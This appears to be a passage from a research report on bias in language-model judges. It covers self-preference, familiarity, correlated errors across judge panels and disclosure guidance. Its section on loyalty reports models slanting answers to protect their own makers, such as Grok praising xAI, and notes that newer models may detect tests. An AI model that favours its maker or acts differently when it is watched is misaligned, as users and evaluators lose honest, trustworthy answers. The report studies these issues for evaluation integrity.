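In 2026, Awuni and colleagues calculated the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-likelihood was −0.69 per token for answers from the judge's own model family and −1.38 for answers from other families. A judge therefore gave a typical token about twice the probability if the text came from its own family.

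They then added this measure to a regression that predicted the judge's support for an answer and already accounted for candidate strength, style and length. Without the measure, the coefficient for a shared family was 0.299 on the log-odds scale, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. Adding it reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, which would raise an even chance to about 53%. The remaining effect was still statistically significant ($p = 0.006$).

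Awuni and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. One reason is that, in this type of regression, adding any good predictor of the verdict rescales the other coefficients, even if that predictor has nothing to do with family. Rescaling usually makes coefficients larger, so it probably did not produce the drop, but it puts the two coefficients on slightly different scales, so their ratio is not a true share.

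A more serious problem is that familiarity may only accompany the real cause of the preference. Suppose a developer trains all its models on answers that open with a short summary. Its judge will assign such answers a high probability, and may also have learned to rate them highly. The judge would then favour its relatives' answers because of the summaries, but the regression would attribute much of this preference to likelihood. Familiar answers may also be better in ways that the other controls miss.

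The remaining 0.116 is no more reliable as a measure of what familiarity leaves unexplained. The likelihood of an answer's first 400 characters is only a rough measure of how familiar the whole answer is, so controlling for it removes only part of the effect of familiarity. Some of the 0.116 could therefore be due to familiarity too.

Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. Researchers could write two versions of each answer with the same facts, length and layout, so that a Qwen judge assigns a higher probability to one version and a Llama judge to the other. If each judge preferred the version it had given the higher probability, quality could not explain both preferences. If the versions came from several models, researchers could check whether model family still mattered when likelihood was equal. It would be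 hard to change the likelihood without adding something else that the judge favours, such as a more cautious tone.

Recognition and familiarity may both contribute to self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that the bias was related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs. The bias was also much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked each answer against a list of requirements. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison helps a judge identify its own answer. But a small preference for familiar text would also matter more in a direct comparison, so this difference does not favour recognition over familiarity, or the reverse.

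Familiarity can also extend beyond a judge's own model family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined data on "AI-AI bias", the tendency of models to choose text written by models, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. If developers train on much of the same material, other models' writing may be nearly as familiar to a judge as its own. The judge could then favour text by models over text by people but show little preference among models.

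### Loyalty to the maker

If judges are loyal to their makers, they should favour their own answers more when each answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Ansari and colleagues tested this with 200 of their medical questions. The same eight judges ranked the same eight answers twice, once without these labels and once with them.

Self-preference fell slightly when the names were visible. The judges moved their own answers up by an average of 1.240 places with names hidden, and by 0.094 places less (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148), a reduction of about 8%, with names shown. Self-preference fell for seven of the eight judges, though only the drop for Claude Opus 5 was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0.78 to 0.54 places. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the strongest self-preference, barely changed,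 from 2.98 to 2.90.

Loyalty cannot explain most of the favour in this experiment, because nearly all of it was there before the judges saw any names. The result does not completely rule out loyalty, however. Developers train their models to be even-handed, and a judge that sees its own name may correct for a possible bias. If that correction were slightly larger than a small increase from loyalty, the net effect would be a small decrease in favour.

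Asking models directly about their makers gives better evidence of loyalty. Finke and Casper did this in the audit that found models from four of seven companies more favourable to their own makers. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before they queried the models. Preregistration matters here because researchers who test many models and prompts have many ways to find a striking result by chance.

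Partiality is the extra favour a model shows when discussing its own maker, after allowing for some models being kinder to everyone and some stories being less damaging than others. xAI had the highest score, at 0.15, followed by DeepSeek at 0.082, Anthropic at 0.047 and OpenAI at 0.036. One of the most extreme responses came from Grok 4.3. The prompt concerned a report that Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, and asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI. Grok replied "No changes needed" and praised the company's transparency.

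Finke and Casper do not know why these models are partial, but they suggest three possible explanations. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation. It may have done so by accident, for example by training on text from its own employees, who tend to write favourably about their employer. Or a model may have developed the goal by itself. At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial, which could mean that developers are improving or that newer models are better at noticing a test.

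Anthropic's newer models sometimes disclosed the conflict. In one response, Claude Opus 4.7 cited "an obvious conflict of interest" in declining to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic. The audit found no such disclosures from other companies' models.

The audit and the medical experiment measured different things, so their results are compatible. Every prompt in the audit concerned a company's conduct, so a favourable response could protect the maker's reputation. The medical judges compared advice to physicians, in which their makers had a much less obvious stake. The medical experiment also left out xAI and DeepSeek, the two companies whose models were most partial. Its judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, where the audit found only small effects, and from Google and Alibaba, where it found none. Even if loyalty carried over fully from discussion to grading, these judges would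 probably show little of it.

Some evidence also suggests that it does not carry over. Models from all seven companies graded the responses in the audit, and Finke and Casper checked whether these judges treated their own makers differently. The estimates ranged from −0.005 to +0.016, and none was distinguishable from zero. The researchers find this unsurprising because the judges were not told which model had written a response. But their formula compares stories about the judge's maker with stories about other companies, and the grading prompt named the company in each story, so it revealed when the judge's maker was involved. The judges rated how favourable a response was, not how good it was, and it is unclear whether bias towards their maker would raise or lower those ratings. The check also does not show how these judges would rate answers from related models.

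### Hiding the authors' names

A common safeguard is to remove the authors' names before judging. The medical experiment suggests that this does little to reduce self-preference, because a shift of 1.24 places remained with the names hidden. The main prompt also told the judges not to work out which model had written an answer, but the bias still appeared.

Blind review works better with human reviewers than with model judges, because people's favouritism often depends on knowing or guessing whose work they are reading. A model can favour a related model's output without identifying the source, because it gives higher scores to that style of writing. An operator therefore has to check how the judge and candidate are related, even when names are hidden.

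Hiding names is still worthwhile because some labels have a large effect. Panickssery and colleagues labelled summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as their own. They showed no clear change on the other dataset, and Llama 2 showed none on either.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied the effect of labels separately from writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, repeating the task 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a 7-point scale. Because the wording came from the shared list, only the choice of sentences could reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier still identified the right model 50.7% of the time,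 against 10% by chance.

Without labels, the judges showed no overall self-preference once the analysis accounted for selection quality and each judge's strictness. This result excludes two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The researchers then labelled individual selections as "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges scored them higher on average. In a follow-up with research proposals, the same labels changed the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale.

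Chae and colleagues see the result without labels as evidence against familiarity, since a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. This is a weak test because likelihood depends heavily on wording, which the experiment deliberately held constant. The effect of the labels is stronger evidence, since familiarity can't explain why the same selection scores higher when the label changes.

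This appears to conflict with the medical experiment, where names slightly reduced self-preference. The kind of label may explain the difference, since a judge may not connect the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Another possible explanation is that the medical judges ranked eight answers side by side, while Chae and colleagues' judges rated one selection at a time. Nobody has yet tried both kinds of label on the same answers. Operators should be most careful with systems that ask a model to review and improve its own draft, because the prompt often tells the model that the draft is its own.

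## Shared errors and the independence of judges

An operator could remove every judge that favours its own answers, its family's or its maker's, and still have a panel whose members make the same mistakes. A judge is impartial if its errors do not depend on who wrote the answer, so that $d_{ji}$ is zero for every candidate. Independence, by contrast, is a relation between judges. Let $E_j$ be 1 when judge $j$ gets an item wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Two judges are independent if

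$$P(E_1 = 1, E_2 = 1) = P(E_1 = 1)\,P(E_2 = 1)$$

If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9%. If both tend to accept invented citations, they may both be wrong on 25%. When every candidate invents citations equally often, this shared error favours no candidate, but the second verdict adds little information to the first. A panel with one judge from each candidate's family can partly cancel the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, because the judges favour different families, but voting cannot cancel an error that all the judges share.

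### The jury theorem

The case for panels rests on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that voters choose between two options by majority, that each voter is right with the same probability $p$ above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. If the number of voters is odd, the probability of a correct majority then rises with that number and approaches 1. For three voters it is $3p^2 - 2p^3$. If $p = 0.7$, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

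Judges on a panel usually don't see each other's verdicts, but they are still not independent, because they all read the same answer and their developers trained them on much of the same text. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), Dietrich and List point out that jurors respond to the evidence and not directly to the defendant's guilt. If the evidence is misleading, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

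Judges may well err independently on items that are equally misleading, which would satisfy one premise of the theorem. But the encyclopedia explains that the other premise fails when those items are misleading enough, because each voter is then wrong more often than right. Extra voters then make the majority worse. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the error rate of a very large panel approaches the share of items on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. If 10% of answers mislead such judges more often than not, the panel will be wrong about 10% of the time, however many judges are added.

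### Effective votes

The number of effective votes puts a figure on the loss. Suppose $k$ judges are each right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between the errors of two judges is $\bar{\rho}$. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\left(1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}\right)$$

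For $n$ independent judges the variance would be $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

A panel of $k$ judges counts as $k$ independent votes if the judges' errors are uncorrelated. The effective number of votes falls as the average correlation between their errors, $\bar{\rho}$, rises, and it reaches one when the correlation is perfect. It cannot exceed $1/\bar{\rho}$ however many judges are added, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges count as about ten independent votes.

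### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied this formula to a panel of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common one served as the gold label.

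Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation for all 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

The 95% confidence interval was 2.07 to 2.31, and a method that does not assume similar correlations for every pair of judges gave 2.16. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

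The same pattern appeared on two more sets of language puzzles and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. The last column gives the accuracy Kohli's simulation predicts for independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
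| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel. Kohli could identify the best judge only because gold labels were available, and operators who have gold labels for every item don't need a judge. On the main test, the nine judges' individual accuracy averaged 67.5%, so the panel gained 4.5 points over the average judge. That gain is useful, but it is a small part of the 26.5 points the panel would have gained if the judges' errors had been independent.

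Unanimous verdicts were also much less reliable than they would have been with independent judges. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli puts the error rate for independent judges at about 0.02%.

Some of those errors may be defensible readings. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label received half of the human votes. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

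Hard items can also make judges fail together without any shared habit. To test this, Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. An item can be easy for people and still hard for every language model, and the test can't separate that from a shared habit. The distinction matters little to an operator deciding whether to add a tenth judge.

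### Different companies, similar mistakes

Judges from different companies were not independent. In Kohli's main test, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude (0.588), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.564). The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Llama models 0.435, not far above the average of 0.389 for judges from different families.

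Kohli then kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, and the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Part of the fall came from having fewer judges, since sets of seven averaged 2.09. The rest came from which judges were removed. They included Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o-mini, two of the three judges whose individual removal most reduced the panel's independence. The more accurate judges that remained tended to fail on the same items.

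Adding judges helped very little after the first few. Five judges had 1.96 effective votes on average, and at this correlation no panel could exceed 2.56. New wording, a different order of labels and more random sampling left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Removing any one of six judges would have raised accuracy, with the largest gain, 1.3 points, coming from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a gain selected from nine trials could easily be due to chance.

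All four of Kohli's tasks have a short list of permitted answers, and only RewardBench resembles the usual work of a judge. Judges may differ more when they grade essays or review code. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o from 2024, are old. The number of effective votes describes how much the vote share varies, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-trading calls, notes that even with three voters, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the majority's accuracy.

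Newer judges on more realistic tasks show the same weakness. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash apply rubrics to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. They compared these judges with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, against an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated those errors. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected Jev's different design to produce different errors.

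On all seven sets of texts with graded criteria, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than people did on six of the seven sets. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because judges that are strict with every candidate can still rank them correctly.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks with known answers, such as spotting faulty code or false claims. The median correlation between repeated votes from the same model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes barely reduced the average loss.

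Open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 in each judge's underlying leaning, which Li and Hai infer from the yes-or-no votes. This figure is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so it doesn't belong in the formula for effective votes. In their simplest model, where all judges are equally accurate and equally correlated, the error rate of an endlessly large panel is

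$$\varepsilon = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $p$ is one judge's accuracy and $\rho$ is the underlying correlation. For $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the result is about 0.14. One judge would be wrong 20% of the time, and infinitely many would still be wrong 14% of the time. After Li and Hai adjusted for task and capability, they found no clear link between belonging to the same family and sharing errors on items that a judge should reject. This fits Kohli's finding that company names are a poor guide to independence.

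### How far the correlation depends on the task

Studies of tasks other than judging report anything from near-total dependence between models to almost none, partly because they measure different things. *Unanimously Bullish* found an error correlation of 0.96 between Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which makes the three models worth 1.03 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. However, it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The figures therefore probably exaggerate how much the models have in common.

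*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models missed a multiple-choice question, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between their deviation scores over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. The margin of error with 62 tasks is roughly 0.25 either way, too small to explain the difference between the two studies' results, but the studies also used different model versions and scoring. An operator therefore has to measure the correlation between two judges on a sample of the task at hand rather than rely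 on published figures. Kohli's estimates stabilized after 200 to 300 items.

### When a judge shares a candidate's mistakes

Shared errors can also distort a ranking when they link a judge to a candidate. Suppose a judge has no answer key and approves any answer that matches the one it would have given. The candidate's apparent accuracy then exceeds its true accuracy by

$$P(\text{both wrong in the same way}) - P(\text{candidate right, judge wrong})$$

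A hypothetical judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and marks candidates against its own answers. A weaker candidate gets 60 right, but the judge rejects 5 of these because its own answers to those questions are wrong. Both are wrong on the other 15 questions the judge misses, and the judge accepts the 9 where they give the same wrong answer, so the candidate scores 64. A stronger candidate gets 90 right, but the judge rejects 12 of these and accepts 5 shared wrong answers, so this candidate scores 83. The judge's errors narrow the gap from 30 points to 19, even though it favours neither candidate.

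In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On a public leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another public leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key to grade the others, the scores were too high for models less accurate than that model, especially those from its own company, and too low for more accurate ones.

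Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even across companies. In the strangest case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so an operator who looked only for declared relationships would have treated them as unrelated.

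Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether the similarity between two models' errors predicts the scores one gives the other. They measured similarity with a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement for agreement expected by chance. The observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, and the chance agreement is that probability for two independent models with the same accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions on average. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which simpler measures of shared failure do not.

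Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the candidates' true accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

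Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to prefer applicants like themselves. The effect can arise without any such preference, because a judge that shares a candidate's misconception will approve the resulting answer. In a separate analysis of 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer errors but share more of them with the strong candidates it compares.

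### Measuring dependence from easy questions

A judge and a candidate that both fail a hard question have little else in common with any certainty, since most models fail it. Joint failure on an easy question is much more informative. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues build a measure on this idea, in four steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty $d$ of each question from the share of other models that fail it.
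2. Estimate the probability that each of the two models fails a question of that difficulty, $p_i$ and $p_j$. If the two are independent at a given difficulty, the expected rate of joint failure is $p_i p_j$.
3. Subtract this from what happened, which is 1 if both failed and 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply the difference by the question's easiness, $1 - d$, and average over all questions.

On a question with $d = 0.1$ that each model had a 10% chance of failing, the expected rate of joint failure is 1%. If both models fail, the question adds $0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.89$ to the total before averaging. On a question with $d = 0.8$ that each had an 80% chance of failing, the expected rate is 64%, so a joint failure adds only $0.36 \times 0.2 = 0.07$.

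Another measure counts how often the two models choose the same wrong option. Some wrong options attract almost everyone, so the researchers estimate from the other models' errors how often two independent models would coincide:

$$c = \sum_k \pi_k^2$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of errors that fall on wrong option $k$. A match adds $(1 - c)(-\ln c)$ to the total, and a mismatch subtracts $c(-\ln c)$. If errors spread evenly over nine wrong options, a match adds 1.95. If 90% of errors fall on one tempting option, it adds about 0.04.

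Kuai and colleagues applied both measures to 18 models from six families, using 1,000 questions on biology and psychology. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had the strongest link on both. But on the measure based on choosing the same wrong option, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o (0.0525) were about as close as GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini (0.0523).

Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini then judged answers to different questions, on law and business. A judge's precision is the share of the answers it approves that are correct. Over-endorsement of a candidate was measured by how far the judge's precision on that candidate's answers fell below its overall precision. Judges tended to over-endorse the candidates with which they had higher dependence scores. The rank correlation was 0.508 for scores based on joint failures and 0.520 for those based on shared wrong options ($p < 0.01$ for both), compared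 with 0.063 for an ordinary correlation between errors. On a set of mathematics problems, the same dependence scores gave correlations of 0.441 and 0.457.

The result for joint failures on mathematics depends on weighting each question by exactly $1 - d$. With no weighting, the correlation was 0.032. The four stronger weightings that the researchers tried gave correlations between 0.180 and 0.275, none of them statistically significant.

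The definition of over-endorsement also disadvantages weak candidates. A judge that approves 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them, would have a precision of 97% for a candidate that is right 90% of the time, but only 76% for one that is right half the time. Weak models also have more easy questions on which they can fail alongside a judge, so candidate accuracy could produce some of the association without any special tie between judge and candidate. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found a link, so accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

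Neither study shows that dependence causes the generous verdicts, and Kuai and colleagues do not identify where the dependence comes from. To test causation directly, researchers would have to make a judge less similar to a candidate without making the judge less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

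## What operators disclose about their judges

An operator has the candidates' answers and the judge's verdicts, so it can test the judge for favouritism or shared errors. Readers of a leaderboard or a company's announcement usually see only the final scores. To decide how far to trust those scores, they need to know which model was the judge, how it is related to the candidates, and whether anyone checked its verdicts.

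Recent guidance often recommends that operators name the judge. It also recommends disclosing financial and other ties between operators and the companies whose models they test, but rarely how the judge itself is related to those models.

### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice on model judges is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. This is the network's first best-practice guidance and is meant for third-party evaluators, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

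The network tells operators to compare a judge's verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample and to check it for bias and calibration. It suggests using several judges and measuring how often they agree. Operators should also keep the judge's logs, model versions and prompts. The network has no rule on conflicts of interest for operators or judges.

The network's advice that operators always grade every candidate with the same judge and criteria could give false reassurance. The advice is meant to ensure that differences in score reflect the answers and not the grading. Using the same judge accounts for strictness, which affects every candidate, but not for self-preference, because the judge may have written some of the answers.

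The guidance is also limited mainly to tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, such as whether they are politically even-handed. Judges usually have more discretion in those tests, so favouritism has more room to affect the results.

Guidance from ISED, Canada's innovation department, comes closer to connecting judge bias with conflicts of interest. ISED asks operators to publish the judge's prompt and model version, and to say how far people audited the automated scores. Its example is a judge that counts refusals and makes the same kind of mistake each time, which skews the total in one direction. Under a separate heading, ISED asks operators to disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer of the model they test.

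That relationship is the operator's, though, not the judge's. A university with no ties to OpenAI could use an OpenAI model to compare OpenAI's latest release with its competitors and truthfully report that it has no relationship with any of the developers. If it also named the judge, as ISED asks, an informed reader could work out the conflict, but other readers would probably take the statement at face value.

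The US guidance was still a draft in early 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until March 31 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a set of voluntary practices. The international network built on this draft and refers operators to it for more detail on scoring answers, including with model judges.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, applies at least indirectly to judges. According to the network, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that a result reflects what is being tested rather than a fault in the procedure. A judge that favours one candidate is such a fault, but an operator is unlikely to look for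 it without first noticing that the judge and the candidate are related.

### Rules for auditors

Proposals for outside audits of AI companies discuss conflicts of interest in much more detail, but they focus on people and firms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, has a report on third-party assessments that discusses the independence of assessors and their methods. It mentions that a scoring method may introduce unrecognised biases, which repeating the test might reveal. It does not mention automated judges or the disclosure of conflicts.

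Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose much stricter rules:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships, and a public register lists their conflicts.
- Lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and anyone else on the audit discloses theirs.
- Staff wait for a set period before they move between an auditor and a company it audits.
- No single client provides too much of an auditor's income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees.

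They also cite AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators that requires disclosure of potential conflicts, including financial dependence.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that open-ended assessments may involve internal assessors if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues, however, do not consider a company's internal auditors independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

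These rules are written for people, but the one on subcontractors suggests how to treat a judge. Brundage and colleagues worry that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work and has a conflict of interest. An independent operator that hands all its grading to a developer's model is in a similar position. The operator's independence is little evidence that the verdicts are unbiased if the operator did not produce them. An auditor following these rules would therefore do well to list its judges in the same register as its subcontractors.

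Another reason to disclose the judge is that its developer may receive the test material. An operator that uses a judge through its developer's online service sends that developer the questions, the answers and often the rubric. This could help the developer improve its next model, even if the judge is perfectly fair. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent.

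### Standard formats for reporting results

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for reporting evaluations, with 45 questions for anyone who uses a model as a judge. The questions cover the judge's model family, version and size, the date of access, the reasons for choosing it, and any tests of its validity and reliability. The accompanying advice covers who is funding the use of the judge. The researchers also ask operators to describe their own background, since nationality, training or class could influence the result.

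None of the form's 45 questions asks how the judge is related to the candidates. A careful reader could discover whether the judge and a candidate come from the same developer by comparing the answer about the judge's model family with the answer about what is being evaluated. But the form would not reveal whether a candidate was trained on the judge's output.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collects evaluation results from many sources in one machine-readable format. By May 2026, the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The paper illustrates why details of how a test was run matter with LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test of general knowledge because different software ran the test.

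Each record states whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the evaluation. Batzner and colleagues include this detail because incentives and trustworthiness can differ between the two. The format also has an optional block for model judges. An operator who fills it in must name each judge and give the prompt, and can add each judge's weight in a panel. The block has no field for a judge's relationship to a candidate.

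A simple program could fill part of this gap by finding records in which judge and candidate share a developer, since model identifiers in the format normally begin with the developer's name. It would miss a candidate trained on the judge's output, and it could misclassify a judge that a competitor had built from an open model. It would also depend on operators filling in an optional block. The researchers deliberately accept incomplete records because a strict format would exclude most existing results.

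### How much operators report

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest count of what operators report. It combines the *Every Eval Ever* records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. Its reporting framework draws on 52 papers about evaluation practice, selected from 748. Under the framework, operators should report the judge's model, prompt and configuration, how they tested its reliability or bias against independent checks, and whether graders could see which model had written an answer.

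They then applied a simpler 28-field version to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They say the detailed view of a result shows the judge's configuration, but they list no judge field among those the system collects. Their headline figures also do not show how often operators name their judges.

Simpler settings are poorly reported. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure for the few settings needed to repeat the test, and 96.5% lacked at least one. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was missing from 93.9%. They also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outside party had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

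These figures describe what reached the database, which may be less than what operators published. The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or about three of the 28 fields, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects missing descriptions and is weak evidence of how well the creators of a typical benchmark documented it. The gap between developers and outside parties may also partly reflect the source of the data, since testing software records settings automatically and a company's announcement does not.

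For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. A reader who suspects that a judge favoured a candidate will therefore seldom find a second result to compare, and when there is one, differences in settings may hide the judge's effect.

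### When a developer's model grades its own models

A developer has the clearest conflict when it runs a test, supplies the judge and enters its own models as candidates. OpenAI did all three in *HealthBench* (2025). The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations, with grading criteria written by 262 physicians. GPT-4.1 grades each reply against these criteria and was also among the first models tested. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 60%, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 with 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52%.

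OpenAI named GPT-4.1 as the judge, released the grading prompt and compared the model's verdicts with those of physicians. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that it was a competent judge, but much weaker evidence that it did not favour OpenAI's models, because agreement averaged over all candidates can hide an error that affects only one or two of them.

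*SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, reports a more thorough check of its judges than most operators run. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, and the researchers compared the majority label with the verdicts of two judges from different companies. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority label in 90.8% of valid cases (kappa 0.857) and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.5% (kappa 0.868).

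Suppose a similar check covers ten candidates with 100 responses each. The judge is wrong on 9% of the responses from nine candidates. It is wrong on 14% of the responses from the tenth, the judge's relative, and the extra errors all favour the relative. The relative's score rises by 5 points, but the judge's overall agreement with people falls only from 91% to 90.5%. The margin of error on that figure is about 1.8 points, so nobody would notice the drop. Reporting agreement separately for each candidate would help, but with 100 responses the margin of error on the relative's figure would be almost 7 points.

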